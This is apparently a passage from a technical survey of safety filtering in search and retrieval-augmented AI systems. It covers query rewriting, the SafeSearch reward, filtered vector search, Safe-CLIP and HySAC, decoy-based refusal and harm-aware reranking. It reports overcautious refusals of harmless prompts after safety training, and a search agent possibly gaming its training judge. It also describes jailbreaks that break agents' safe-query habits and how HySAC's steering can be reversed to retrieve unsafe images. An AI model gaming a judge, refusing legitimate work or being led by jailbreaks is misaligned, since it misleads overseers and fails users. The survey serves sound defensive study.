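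Wording affects RAG systems in a similar way. *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (2025) examined Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity and found that when a health question had a built-in assumption, the systems drew on different sources and gave answers that reinforced it.

Few researchers have published methods for rewriting search queries towards a safer purpose. The closest match is for health questions. In *Generating Effective Health-Related Queries for Promoting Reliable Search Results*, Carrera, Fernández-Pichel and Losada (2025) used GPT-4 in two steps. The model first briefly described what the searcher probably wanted and what helpful and harmful pages would look like, then used this description to write five alternative queries. The table shows compatibility scores for the original queries and the average for the rewritten ones.

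| Collection | BM25, helpful | BM25, harmful | MiniLM, helpful | MiniLM, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2020 | 0.214 → 0.197 | 0.047 → 0.045 | 0.226 → 0.274 | 0.078 → 0.085 |
| TREC 2021 | 0.129 → 0.106 | 0.145 → 0.103 | 0.132 → 0.138 | 0.136 → 0.134 |
| TREC 2022 | 0.173 → 0.095 | 0.144 → 0.056 | 0.179 → 0.189 | 0.131 → 0.135 |
| CLEF 2016 | 0.101 → 0.087 | 0.272 → 0.157 | 0.095 → 0.099 | 0.211 → 0.196 |

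With BM25, rewriting reduced the harmful score on every collection, but it reduced the helpful score too. On the 2022 questions, the harmful score fell by 61% and the helpful score by 45%. Part of both falls may be an artefact, because assessors labelled only some of the pages in each collection. A rewritten query can bring up unlabelled pages, which count as neither helpful nor harmful. With MiniLM, rewriting raised the helpful score on every collection but had little effect on the harmful score, which rose slightly on two collections.

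The query rewrites that best reduced harmful results often added words about safety or scientific evidence, such as changing "baking soda cancer" to "baking soda cancer prevention evidence from health organizations". But similar rewrites could have opposite effects. For a query about breast milk and COVID-19, a version asking whether an infected mother can safely breastfeed reduced harmful results, while "Breastfeeding guidelines for mothers with COVID-19" made the results worse. Carrera and colleagues can't yet explain which rewrites will succeed.

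Most published rewriters for requests that might be malicious are built for chatbots. Shen and colleagues' guard model sorts requests into four levels, from completely harmless to completely harmful, and rejects only the completely harmful ones. It rewrites borderline harmful requests to remove the risky part, and may rewrite harmless ones to make them clearer. The 7B version missed 1.2% of harmful prompts and refused almost no harmless ones, far better than the guards in the earlier table.

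However, the scoring favours this model. A two-way guard makes an error whenever it flags a harmless prompt, but this model can rewrite the prompt without the benchmark counting a refusal, even if the new version no longer covers what the user wanted to know. For example, if a researcher asks how a scam works and gets an answer about how to avoid scams, the benchmark doesn't count a refusal even though the question went unanswered. Training and testing also both used WildGuard to judge the safety of rewrites.

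Image search systems can redirect a query without changing its words. CLIP, a widely used model, places images and captions in one embedding space, so a caption retrieves the images closest to it. In *ShieldCLIP*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) retrained CLIP to move unsafe captions and images towards safe counterparts while keeping safe ones where they were. When they searched a pool of safe and unsafe images with unsafe captions, the top result was harmful for 95.2% of captions with the original CLIP and 3.5% with the retrained version. The rate was 32.1% with the method from *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (2025), which also steers unsafe queries towards safe items.

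The training labels mattered a great deal. A language model and an image generator produced the supposedly unsafe examples, but in 47.7% of the pairs the caption, the image or both were harmless. When Poppi and colleagues treated every generated example as unsafe, the harmful rate was 14.1% instead of 3.5%, so redirecting harmless material made the system less safe as well as less accurate. Stronger redirection lowered the rate further, to 1.5%, but images generated with the retrained model then matched their prompts less well.

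This test was favourable because the pool contained a safe counterpart for each unsafe caption. In a data void, a text search may have no such counterpart to return.

### Training the agent to write safe queries

A search agent writes its own queries, so a developer can train it to write safer ones instead of adding a separate rewriter. Safety-trained models already do this to some extent. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (Yang, Padarha et al., 2025) found that when asked about money laundering, a Qwen agent searched for its legal consequences. A Llama agent with web search was less safe, sending harmful queries in 57.1% of cases.

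Developers commonly train search agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score depends only on accuracy, the agent learns to send queries that closely match the request, which is useful for trivia but harmful when the user wants help with a crime. Yang and colleagues found that after such training, adversarial prompts broke the models' habit of sending safer queries much more easily than in the original models.

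Zhan and colleagues designed SafeSearch to train for accuracy and safety together. They mixed 79,168 ordinary questions that have known answers with 12,204 harmful requests. On an ordinary question, the agent earns 1 point for an exactly correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. On a harmful request, a judge model scores both the final answer and each query. Leaving out small penalties for bad formatting, the reward is

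$$R = 0.5\left[F + 0.01\,(v_1 + 0.9\,v_2 + 0.81\,v_3)\right]$$

$F$ is −1.5 if the final answer is unsafe, and otherwise the answer's helpfulness score from 1 to 4. Each $v$ is the score for one query, which is +1 if the judge labels the query safe, −3.5 if unsafe, and 0 if the agent didn't make that search. The factors 0.9 and 0.81 give later queries less weight.

An agent that makes one safe search and gives a safe answer with a helpfulness of 3 earns 1.505 points. With an unsafe search and the same answer, it earns 1.4825. A bare refusal without a search earns 0.5, and an unsafe search followed by an unsafe answer earns about −0.77. The total therefore depends mostly on the final answer and only slightly on the query reward. However, training applies the query reward where the query ends, which gives the model a more precise signal about what it did wrong.

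The main results are for a 7B Qwen model. The first test set is the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark, with 919 harmful requests from several sources. StrongREJECT has 313 more, and WildTeaming supplies 500 jailbreaks.

| Test set | Original model, no search | Agent trained for accuracy | SafeSearch agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redteaming Resistance, harmful rate | 16.2% | 32.4% | 2.2% |
| StrongREJECT, harmful rate | 14.3% | 36.3% | 0.2% |
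| WildTeaming, harmful rate | 81.7% | 87.3% | 1.9% |
| TriviaQA, correct answers | 39.2% | 54.9% | 54.9% |

The agent became much safer without losing accuracy on TriviaQA. The smaller 3B model improved less. Its harmful rate on the first set fell from 51.4% to 14.3%, and it still gave unsafe answers to 48.9% of the jailbreaks.

### Where the improvement comes from

The SafeSearch agent also searched less often. The share of Redteaming Resistance requests that led to a search fell from 72.8% to 21.8%. Since searching is associated with harmful answers, some of the gain could come from searching less.

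The original model's results give a rough ceiling for this effect. If removing search returned the accuracy-trained agent to the original model's behaviour, its harmful rate would fall from 32.4% to 16.2%, which is about 54% of the total improvement. The same calculation gives 61% for StrongREJECT and 7% for the jailbreaks. Searching less may therefore explain around half of the gain on plain harmful requests but very little of it on jailbreaks, and the rest must come from a change in how the model answers.

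Zhan and colleagues also removed parts of the reward and retrained the agent. These results are for the Redteaming Resistance requests:

| Training | Harmful rate | Helpfulness of safe answers (1 to 4) | Requests that led to a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 32.4% | 2.55 | 72.8% |
| Full SafeSearch | 2.2% | 2.69 | 21.8% |
| Without the query reward | 8.9% | 2.42 | 41.9% |
| Without the helpfulness score | 2.6% | 1.81 | 31.9% |
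| Without either | 3.0% | 1.84 | 15.3% |

Training with only a reward for safe final answers brought the harmful rate down to 3.0% (last row). So the query reward isn't necessary for safety if the developer will accept an agent that mostly refuses. It becomes useful when training also rewards helpfulness, which gives the agent a reason to search and say more. In that case, the query reward cut the harmful rate from 8.9% to 2.2%.

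It also halved the amount of searching. The penalty for an unsafe query is 3.5 times the reward for a safe one, so on the query reward alone, a first search is worthwhile only if the judge is at least 78% likely to label the query safe. The agent may have learned to write safer queries, to skip doubtful ones, or both. Separating the effect of better queries from that of fewer queries would require comparing agents that search equally often. Without the helpfulness score, adding the query reward doubled searching, from 15.3% to 31.9%, presumably because safe queries then earned points that a refusal didn't.

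The judge is another reason for caution. GPT-OSS-20B scored the answers both during training and in the main evaluation, so the agent may have learned to satisfy that judge in particular. Zhan and colleagues checked this by having Claude Sonnet 4, which agreed with human labels more often, judge the answers again. Under Claude, the SafeSearch agent's harmful rates were 7.2%, 5.9% and 15.7% on the three sets, against 34.5%, 40.6% and 91.5% for the accuracy-trained agent. That is a reduction of 79% to 85%, compared with 93% to 99% under the training judge, and the gain in helpfulness disappeared.

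SafeSearch also made the agent refuse more legitimate requests. On 300 harmless prompts that sound risky, the refusal rate rose from 1.0% for the accuracy-trained agent to 12.1%. One prompt asked which harmless compounds could imitate a dangerous reaction for a YouTube video. The agent declined but offered to suggest safe alternatives, which the benchmark counted as a refusal. Without the helpfulness score, the refusal rate was 27.3%.

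Yang and colleagues avoid using a judge during training. Before training, they compare the model's internal activations when it begins a harmful query and when it begins a harmless one. The average difference gives a direction in the activation space. During training on ordinary questions, they subtract a penalty when a new query's activations point in that direction:

$$\text{reward} = \text{accuracy} - \lambda \max(0,\; h \cdot d)$$

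Here $h$ is the activation vector at the start of the query, $d$ is the harmful direction, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. About 10% to 14% of the harmless training queries fell on the harmful side, enough for the penalty to have an effect. The penalty restored the original models' level of query safety with little loss of accuracy, while a penalty on a random direction did nothing. Unlike SafeSearch, this method needs no harmful requests in the training data, but it is meant only to preserve the safety the model started with.

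### Harm that a single query doesn't show

A user can hide a harmful purpose behind a story or a professional pretext. *SRD-GUARD* (2026) describes a defence that rewrites the prompt into five variants without the unnecessary context. Four language models then score the original and the variants for risk from 0 to 10. The system blocks the request if any version scores 6 or more, and passes the original prompt unchanged if all score below 3. Otherwise, the decision also depends on how much the score changed when the context was removed. Removing context could expose a disguised request, but it could also make a harmless one look more dangerous, such as a novelist's question about a poisoning, and scoring six versions gives a harmless prompt six chances to reach the blocking threshold.

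Rewriting one query can't reveal harm that is spread over several. Someone who wants to find a former partner might search for the name of her running club, then its weekly route, then the nearest car park. Each query is ordinary, but the combined results show where she will be. The judge in SafeSearch receives one query at a time, without the request or the earlier queries, so it would probably label all three safe. The reward for the final answer could still discourage an agent from combining the results if the judge recognises the answer as harmful.

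Giving the judge the request and the full list of queries would be a fairly simple improvement. It wouldn't help if the user asked the three questions in separate conversations and combined the answers. To catch that, the operator would have to keep and examine every user's search history, including the worried parent's and the toxicologist's.

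## Filtering in the index and the retriever

An operator who would rather not examine people's searches can run a classifier on the documents instead. This happens before anyone searches, so even a slow classifier doesn't add to the response time. The classifier gives each document a label or a harm score between 0 and 1, which the retriever later uses to leave the document out or rank it lower.

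### Labelling documents in advance

A label fixed at indexing time applies to everyone who might ask. For the page about police GPS trackers, the operator has to pick one label that serves both the law student and the driver who wants to escape the police, so the decision depends on the mix of people who retrieve the page. Let $a$ be the share of those requests that are malicious. If each answer to a legitimate request is worth 1 and each answer to a malicious one costs $h$, keeping the page is worthwhile when

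$$1-a > h\,a$$

With $a = 0.001$, deletion makes sense only if the harm from one malicious use outweighs the benefit of 999 legitimate ones. A working recipe for a nerve agent may well meet that condition, but the tracker page almost certainly doesn't, so a sensible operator keeps the page and the driver can still find it.

False health advice suits advance labelling better, because it is wrong for every reader, but the classifier has to know the medical answer.

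Guard models are already unreliable on pages they classify without the user's request, and they are less reliable on long documents. Most systems cut documents into chunks before indexing them, and the operator can label each chunk or the whole document. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, independently of one another. If one flagged chunk is enough to reject a document, a harmless document of 50 chunks has about a 40% chance of rejection. Averaging the scores over the document can miss harmful material, because one page of dangerous instructions in a 50-page manual barely changes the average.

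Labelling each chunk separately avoids both problems but makes the result depend on where the text is cut. A first-aid page might read: "Many people hold ice against a burn. This can damage the skin." If a chunk ends after the first sentence, it seems to describe normal practice, and the next chunk warns against something it doesn't name. A cut can also split a dangerous procedure into two halves that each look harmless, and the generator can put them back together if the retriever returns both. Overlapping chunks would reduce these errors but add more text to classify.

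Labels also go out of date. A site's owner can edit a page after the crawl, medical advice changes, and the operator may adopt a new policy or a better classifier. How quickly a correction takes effect depends on where the system keeps the label. *RACORN* (Kim and Choe, 2026) distinguishes search indexes that build labels into their structure from those that look up the label during the search. With a lookup, the next search uses the corrected label. Built-in labels make searches faster, but an outdated label stays in place until someone updates the index, and some designs don't support deleting an entry.

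### Filtering before, during or after the search

Comparing the query's embedding with every document's takes too long in a large collection, so most vector searches use an approximate method. The most common index, HNSW, links each vector to some of its neighbours, and a search follows the links towards the query. Other indexes group the vectors into clusters and search only the clusters nearest the query.

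Filtered search returns only results that pass a test, such as having no harm label. The literature on it mostly concerns filtering by price, date or access rights, but the mechanics are the same. Amanbayev, Tsan and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases*, measure recall against an exact search of the documents that pass the filter, rather than against all relevant documents. If a classifier wrongly flags the best page on burns, that page is left out of the comparison and the search can still have a recall of 1. The recall figures below therefore account for documents the search misses, but not for those removed by wrong labels.

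The share of documents that pass the filter greatly affects how much computation a search takes. Papers usually call this share "selectivity", but *Survey of Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search over the Vector-Scalar Hybrid Data* (2025) uses that word for the share that fails, so "pass rate" is clearer.

Filtering before the search means listing the documents that pass and comparing the query with each of them. The result is exact, and the search is fast if the list is short. Kim and Choe found it the fastest method at pass rates below about 0.5%, when the list already existed. A harm filter normally passes nearly everything, so using this method at request time would mean a brute-force search of almost the whole collection. If the filter is the same for every user, the operator can get the same effect with far less computation by building the index without the flagged documents.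 Filtering at request time is useful when labels change often or when different users, such as children and toxicologists, need different filters.

Filtering during the search has two basic forms. An HNSW search can follow links through any document but add only passing ones to its results. To collect 100 results at a pass rate of 1%, it must check about 10,000 documents. A method called ACORN-1 saves time by moving only to passing documents within two links of its current position. Kim and Choe compared the two on 25 million captioned web images from the LAION collection, using a filter that passed images at random.

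| Pass rate | ACORN-1, recall | ACORN-1, time | HNSW, recall | HNSW, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.729 | 3.6 ms | 0.955 | 30.0 ms |
| 1% | 0.409 | 3.7 ms | 0.960 | 77.2 ms |
| 0.5% | 0.120 | 3.2 ms | 0.963 | 145.5 ms |
| 0.1% | 0.003 | 0.1 ms | 0.969 | 616.7 ms |

At a pass rate of 0.1%, ACORN-1 is fast only because its search runs out of documents to visit and stops early. Kim and Choe's own method, RACORN-1, lets the search go through a limited number of documents that fail the filter to reach others, but never returns them. At a pass rate of 1%, it was 1.3 to 8.4 times as fast as HNSW at reaching a recall of 0.9 on their eight test indexes.

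Filtering after the search is the simplest to add, because the system searches as usual and then discards the flagged results. *Benchmarking Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Algorithms on Transformer-based Embedding Vectors* (2025) recommends filtering either after or during the search when most documents pass the filter. When few pass, filtering afterwards may leave too few results. In *Attribute Filtering in Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025), HNSW with filtering afterwards often failed to reach 90% recall, while cluster-based indexes reached it reliably.

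For most requests, a harm filter lets most documents through. *An In-Depth Study of Filter-Agnostic Vector Search on a PostgreSQL Database System* (Lu, Caminal and colleagues, 2026) compares how much work different methods need to reach 95% recall on five million text embeddings. At a pass rate of 1%, a method that checks labels first computed 246 distances, while one that follows links regardless of labels computed 23,000. At a pass rate of 90%, the figures were about 1,400 and 1,300, and the second method also made far fewer label checks. So if flagged documents are rare and scattered, almost any method of filtering them out will do.

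### When flagged documents surround the query

Flagged documents are not scattered, however. They cluster around particular topics, and a malicious query lands in the middle of a cluster.

Suppose the system needs $k$ documents and a share $p$ of the candidates near the query is flagged. Since a share $1-p$ survives, it needs about

$$\frac{k}{1-p}$$

candidates. For $k=5$ and $p=0.6$, that is 12.5. This is only an average. If each candidate has an independent 60% chance of a flag, 13 candidates leave fewer than five survivors about 35% of the time, and it takes 20 to bring the risk down to about 5%.

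The value of $p$ is rarely known in advance. *Generalized Range Filtering Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026) describes how Milvus, a vector database, handles this by fetching $k$ candidates and doubling the number until at least $k$ pass. In the example, Milvus would typically fetch 5, then 10, then 20, for a total of 35 candidates over three searches.

The value of $p$ for the whole collection is a poor guide to how many candidates a query needs. If 1,000 of a million documents are flagged, $p$ is 0.001, and the formula gives 5.005 candidates. But for a malicious query, nearly all of the nearest documents may be flagged. In the tests by BehnamGhader and colleagues, harmful passages usually ranked first for such queries, although they were a tiny part of the collection. At $p=0.99$, five results would need 500 candidates. In the worst case, all 1,000 flagged documents are closer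 to the query than any other, and the system has to fetch 1,005. If it started with five candidates and doubled the number each time, it would need nine searches. In the same case, a system that gives its reranker 100 candidates would have none left after filtering.

Amanbayev and colleagues propose a measure of this mismatch. They divide the pass rate among the query's nearest neighbours by the pass rate in the whole collection, and convert the ratio $r$ to a scale from −1 to 1:

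$$\rho = \frac{r-1}{r+1}$$

A $\rho$ of zero means the filter is unrelated to the query. If 99.9% of all documents pass the filter but only 2% of those near a malicious query do, $r$ is 0.02 and $\rho$ is −0.96. In the paper's test data, which filtered on film ratings and vote counts, the average $\rho$ was close to zero, so the speed and recall results don't carry over directly to harm filters. A film's rating has little to do with its synopsis, but a harm label depends on the text that the embedding represents.

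Other tests do place the failing documents near the query. In one of Kim and Choe's tests, the pass rate was 1%, and the documents farthest from the query made up four-fifths of those that passed. This made HNSW about five times slower, and ACORN-1 never reached a recall of 0.05. Lu and colleagues found that at the same pass rate, moving the passing documents from near the query to far away cut the throughput of link-following methods by 44% to 89%. Throughput rose by 6% for ScaNN, a cluster-based index that doesn't depend on finding a path between neighbours. These filters still differ from a harm filter, which passes nearly everything overall and almost nothing near a malicious query. The closest match is probably Lu and colleagues' test in which 90% of documents passed and the failures tended to be near the query. In that test, NaviX, a link-following method with adaptive rules, was efficient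 again.

A bigger problem than recall or speed is that fetching more candidates to replace the flagged ones can undo the filter. If the 20 documents nearest to a malicious query are all harmful and the classifier catches 15 of them, a retriever that keeps fetching until five pass will give the generator the five that the classifier missed. The generator would also receive five harmful documents if there were no filter. The missed documents may be less explicit than the ones caught, but a classifier that catches 75% of harmful documents has otherwise achieved nothing. If the system fetched only five candidates and didn't replace the flagged ones, the generator would receive 1.25 harmful documents on average.

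If the retriever doesn't replace flagged documents, an ordinary user, such as a toxicologist whose topic triggers false alarms, might get two documents instead of five. A reasonable compromise is to cap the number of candidates and treat a high share of flagged documents as a warning about the query itself.

### Removal and demotion

Instead of removing a flagged document, a retriever can lower its score. A simple rule subtracts a penalty from the document's similarity $s$ to the query:

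$$\text{score} = s - \lambda h$$

Here $h$ is the document's harm score from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For example, a page that wrongly recommends ice for burns might have $s=0.82$ and $h=0.9$, and a correct page $s=0.78$ and $h=0.1$. With $\lambda=0.1$, the wrong page's score falls to 0.73 and the correct page's to 0.77, so the correct page moves ahead.

This works because a good alternative ranks close behind. In a data void, the best harmless page might have a similarity of only 0.45 and a harm score of 0. To rank it above a harmful page with $s=0.82$ and $h=0.9$, $\lambda$ would have to exceed 0.41. A penalty that strong would also push many false positives far down the ranking. With $\lambda=0.45$, the score of a toxicology page with a similarity of 0.80 and a mistaken harm score of 0.6 would drop to 0.53. Demotion therefore suits health misinformation,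 where correct pages usually exist, better than it suits requests for weapons or searches in a community's code words.

A person reading search results can scroll down to a demoted link, but a generator gets only the top $k$ documents, so with $k=5$ a document demoted to sixth place is unavailable for that query. It can still be retrieved by a differently worded query, and a search agent writes several. Removing the document from the index prevents this, but also withholds it from toxicologists with a legitimate need for it, however they word their queries. The case for removal is strongest when a document has almost no legitimate readers and would cause very serious harm if the wrong person found it. Demotion is safer when the classifier is unreliable, because a wrongly flagged document can still appear if it matches the query much better than the alternatives.

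An operator that sends queries to an outside search engine can only drop or reorder the results that come back. It can't remove anything from the index.

### Retrievers that redirect unsafe queries

A developer can also change the embeddings so that an unsafe query no longer lies close to unsafe documents. Most of this work concerns image search with CLIP, and ShieldCLIP builds on two earlier models.

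Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023), in *Safe-CLIP*, generated 165,000 sets of four items, each with a safe caption, a matching image and an unsafe version of both. The unsafe versions cover twenty categories, including violence, nudity and drug use. Write $T_0$ for the original text encoder, $T$ for the retrained one, $t$ for a safe caption and $t^*$ for its unsafe version. The training aims for

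$$T(t^*) \approx T_0(t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad T(t) \approx T_0(t)$$

The training aims to give a violent caption the embedding its peaceful version originally had, while leaving the embeddings of peaceful captions unchanged. The same aims apply to images. Because the training matches the new text embeddings to the original image embeddings, an operator could probably replace only the query encoder and keep an existing image index.

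*Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* presents HySAC, which keeps safe and unsafe material apart instead of merging them. It uses hyperbolic space, a curved geometry in which the available room grows very quickly with distance from the centre. This makes it a natural fit for hierarchies, with general concepts near the centre and specific ones farther out. HySAC treats an unsafe item as a specific case of a safe one, so the training places safe captions closest to the centre, followed by safe images, unsafe captions and unsafe images. To make a search safer, the system moves the query towards the centre:

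$$q' = c + \tau\,\frac{q-c}{\lVert q-c\rVert}$$

The new query $q'$ lies in the same direction from the centre $c$ as the original query $q$, but at a distance $\tau$ typical of safe material. The direction encodes the topic, so the results should stay relevant.

The table compares the models on generated captions and images. Except in the first row, the searches covered safe and unsafe images together.

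| Top result | CLIP | Safe-CLIP | HySAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe caption returns its own image (safe images only) | 36.8% | 45.9% | 49.8% |
| Unsafe caption returns the safe version of its image | 2.0% | 8.0% | 30.5% |
| Unsafe caption returns its own unsafe image | 68.4% | 47.7% | 81.1% (steered towards unsafe) |

Safe-CLIP still returned the matching unsafe image first for nearly half of the unsafe captions. It did much better with real pictures. When Poppi and colleagues mixed 1,000 nude images with 10,000 ordinary ones and searched with unsafe captions, the top result was unsafe for 57.1% of captions with CLIP and 8.4% with Safe-CLIP. For a set of images showing violence, discrimination and other harms, the rate fell from 47.8% to 16.7%. These tests may have been easier because the unsafe images weren't made to match the captions.

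The HySAC paper reports a similar test with captions from all twenty categories. On the nude images, 96.2% of HySAC's results were safe, compared with 92.6% for Safe-CLIP and 78.2% for CLIP. On the broader set, Safe-CLIP did slightly better than HySAC, with 83.4% against 80.1%. The real images had no safe counterparts, so the test couldn't measure whether the safe results were relevant, and a retriever that returned an unrelated safe image for every unsafe caption would get a perfect score.

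The last row of the first table shows a risk specific to HySAC. Because the model keeps unsafe material in its own region, anyone who controls $\tau$ can move queries outwards instead. HySAC then found the matching unsafe image more often than the original CLIP did. The researchers present this as a feature for moderators and for users who want a choice, but it makes the model's safety depend on who controls $\tau$. HySAC can also classify images by their distance from the centre. On a mixed test set, it missed fewer unsafe images than five dedicated classifiers but wrongly flagged 16.5% of the safe ones, about twice the highest rate among the five.

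Both models did better than CLIP on safe captions, but familiarity with the data probably explains most of the gain. The training and test data came from the same source, and a hyperbolic version of CLIP trained on that data without HySAC's safety hierarchy scored 50.0% on the first row. Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) report in *SafeR-CLIP* that earlier safety training caused large drops in CLIP's general performance. They attribute the drops to forcing each unsafe concept towards one predetermined safe target. Their method chooses the closest safe concept instead, and it recovered up to 8.0% of accuracy on tasks outside the training data.

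Filtering the training data was less effective than redirection. Poppi and colleagues also tested a CLIP model trained on DataComp, a dataset whose creators had filtered out unsafe material. It returned a nude image first for 55.6% of the unsafe captions, almost as often as the original CLIP.

Redirection depends on recognising an unsafe query, so it offers nothing against false health advice, where the query is harmless.

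### Documents that trigger a refusal

In *RAR*, Buonocore and Parimbelli (2025) add harmful-looking decoy documents to the index, a method they call Retrieval Augmented Rejection. The decoys describe malicious intentions and carry a hidden flag, but they don't need to contain usable instructions. For each request, the retriever searches the decoys and the ordinary documents together. If it returns too many decoys, or ranks one too high, the system refuses before anything reaches the generator.

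This makes the flagged share $p$ a useful signal instead of a nuisance. It also avoids part of the dual-use problem, because the flag is on a decoy that describes an intention, not on a useful page. The tracker page can stay in the index unflagged, alongside a flagged decoy about someone who wants to escape the police. The driver's question should be closer to the decoy and the student's closer to the page, if the embeddings separate the two well enough.

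Buonocore and Parimbelli tested the method on HarmfulQA, a set of 1,960 harmful questions in 98 subtopics. A language model without safety training wrote a decoy for each subtopic. They held out a tenth of the questions for testing and compared the results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own refusals and with Llama Guard 3.

| Method | Harmful requests blocked | Safe requests passed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
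| Retrieval Augmented Rejection | 88.8% | 73.0% | 0.788 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.4% | 93.3% | 0.822 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 51.5% | 97.8% | 0.779 |
| Rejection first, then Claude | 90.8% | 71.9% | 0.790 |

The decoys blocked more harmful requests than any other single method, but they also blocked 27% of the safe ones. Claude had the best published F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one number. The published scores seem to count passing a safe request as the success. If blocking a harmful request counts as the success instead, the decoys score higher, at about 0.83 to Claude's 0.79. The choice between them therefore depends on whether an operator cares more about missed harm or false alarms.

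The test favoured the decoys because they came from the same 98 subtopics as the test questions, and because Buonocore and Parimbelli chose the refusal thresholds after looking at the test results. The researchers acknowledge that the method is only as good as its library of decoys. A request on a subject that nobody thought to include would probably pass. But an operator can cover a new scam by adding one document, without retraining anything, and can trace each refusal to the decoy that caused it.

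Decoys also take up places in the results. If two of the top five are decoys and the request still passes, the system has to drop them, which leaves the generator with three documents unless the retriever fetches more.

Retrieval Augmented Rejection adds a refusal to an ordinary retriever without changing the retriever. Training a text retriever to decline malicious queries is harder, and safety training for chat models transfers poorly to retrievers built on them. In 2025, BehnamGhader and colleagues wrote that an important goal for future work is a retriever that can't carry out malicious requests but still handles harmless ones. *LLM2Vec-Gen* measures safety as lower accuracy on their malicious queries, but lower accuracy doesn't meet this goal because the retriever still returns something.

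A retriever needs a result that means "no answer" in order to decline a query, and a flagged decoy could serve as one. A developer could train the retriever to pull malicious queries towards the decoys, much as Safe-CLIP pulls unsafe captions towards safe images. The training would also need many harmless questions on the same subjects, or the retriever would learn to refuse a toxicologist's questions about poisons as well as a poisoner's.

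## Filtering at the reranker

A toxicologist and a poisoner may need the same page, and a retriever that compares stored vectors is unlikely to distinguish between the two users. The reranker is the first stage where it is computationally practical to process the question and the document as one text. It could therefore score the page as harmless for one user and harmful for the other, as long as their questions differ.

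### Reading the question and the page together

Pradeep, Ma and colleagues describe a typical reranker, monoT5, in *H2oloo at TREC 2020*. Its input is the query, the document and the word "Relevant:", and it is trained to continue with "true" or "false". The probability of "true" is the relevance score. A harm classifier can use the same format with a different final question.

Because the reranker has to run once for every candidate, the Waterloo system first uses BM25 to select 1,000 documents. Scoring them at a typical reranker's speed would take 2.5 to 7.5 seconds, which is fine for a research evaluation but slow for a chatbot. A second model, duoT5, takes the query and two documents and estimates which document is more relevant. It runs on only the top 50, because 50 documents already make 2,450 ordered pairs.

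The input length is also limited. monoT5 accepts 512 tokens, so Pradeep and colleagues split the pages for the health questions into overlapping six-sentence passages and gave each page the score of its most relevant passage. This makes sense for relevance, but a harm classifier that reads only that passage will miss dangerous advice elsewhere on the page.

### Subtracting harm from relevance

Let $r$ be the probability that a document is relevant and $h$ the probability that it is harmful to this asker. Suppose that a relevant document is worth 1 and a harmful one costs $\lambda$. The expected value of showing the document is then

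$$\text{score} = r - \lambda h$$

If the value of a list is the sum of the values of its documents, the best list of $k$ documents contains the $k$ highest-scoring ones, because swapping any of them for a lower-scoring document reduces the total. When $\lambda = 0$, this rule is the probability ranking principle. The formula has the same form as the retriever's penalty for flagged documents, except that $h$ can now depend on the question as well as the document.

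Take four candidates:

| Document | Relevance | Harm | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| D | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

At $\lambda = 0$ the order is A, B, C, D. At $\lambda = 0.5$ it is B, C, D, A, so a system that keeps only the top three documents drops A. Any $\lambda$ between 0.39 and 1 gives this same order. Above 1, the nearly harmless B falls below C.

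Now suppose that all four documents have a harm score of 0.9. At $\lambda = 0.5$ each of them loses 0.45, and the order is A, B, C, D again. Raising $\lambda$ doesn't help, because that lowers every score by the same amount. The generator receives the three most relevant harmful documents, just as it would without a filter. This is close to what happens with a malicious request or in a data void, where nearly every good match is harmful.

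The remedy is a separate limit on harm, which works at any $\lambda$. If the system drops every document with a harm score above 0.8, the list is empty, which is correct if the scores are accurate. The system could instead drop every document with a negative overall score, since showing nothing scores 0, but at $\lambda = 0.5$ all four documents still pass, and $\lambda$ would have to exceed 1.05 to remove A.

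The formula also shows when joint reading is worthwhile. A harm score that depends only on the question is the same for every candidate, so it can't change their order, and with a cut-off it acts as a query filter. A score that depends only on the document could be stored in the index without adding to response time. The reranker therefore helps only when harm depends on the combination of question and document. Even when given both texts, the guard model that Nawal and colleagues tested responded mainly to the request, so using it as a harm score would flag most of the candidates for a harmful request and leave their ranking largely unchanged.

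### Vera and the supplied answers

The longest test of harm-aware reranking was in the TREC health tracks, from 2020 to 2022. The 2020 questions were about COVID-19, such as whether gargling salt water can prevent it (NIST, *Proceedings*, 2020). The collection contained news from January to April 2020.

The Waterloo group's method, later named Vera, uses a second model to classify what a page claims. Given the question and the page's most relevant passage, the model outputs "true", "weak" or "false", depending on whether the passage presents the treatment as effective. These labels don't indicate whether the claim is correct. Pradeep and colleagues trained the model in about 40 minutes on assessors' judgements from the 2019 track. The organisers supplied the correct answer to each question, and the system ranked pages by the probability of "true" if the answer was yes and of "false" if it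 was no.

Harm in this design depends on both the page and the question. A long page may make a dozen claims, and the question determines which of them matter.

| Ranking, 2020 | Helpful | Harmful | Helpful minus harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.368 | 0.120 | 0.248 |
| monoT5, original question | 0.440 | 0.113 | 0.327 |
| monoT5, question reworded to state the correct answer | 0.511 | 0.075 | 0.436 |
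| Reworded question, monoT5 then duoT5 | 0.549 | 0.080 | 0.469 |
| Label prediction alone | 0.449 | 0.015 | 0.434 |
| Average of label prediction and reworded monoT5 | 0.490 | 0.016 | 0.474 |

On the reworded questions, label prediction reduced the harmful score by 80% and the helpful score by 12% compared with monoT5. Pradeep and colleagues suspect that the small training set caused the drop in the helpful score. Averaging label prediction's scores with monoT5's kept nearly all of the reduction in the harmful score and lowered the helpful score by only 4%.

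*Vera* (2021) reports that Waterloo's best run beat the second-best by 19.2 points on the main measure, a relative gain of 68%. Those figures fit the averaged run, which scored 0.474, and a runner-up at 0.282. The runner-up must be another team's, because seven of Waterloo's other runs also scored above 0.282. The 68% therefore measures the whole system's lead, and label prediction accounts for little of it, since reworded questions and relevance reranking alone reached 0.469.

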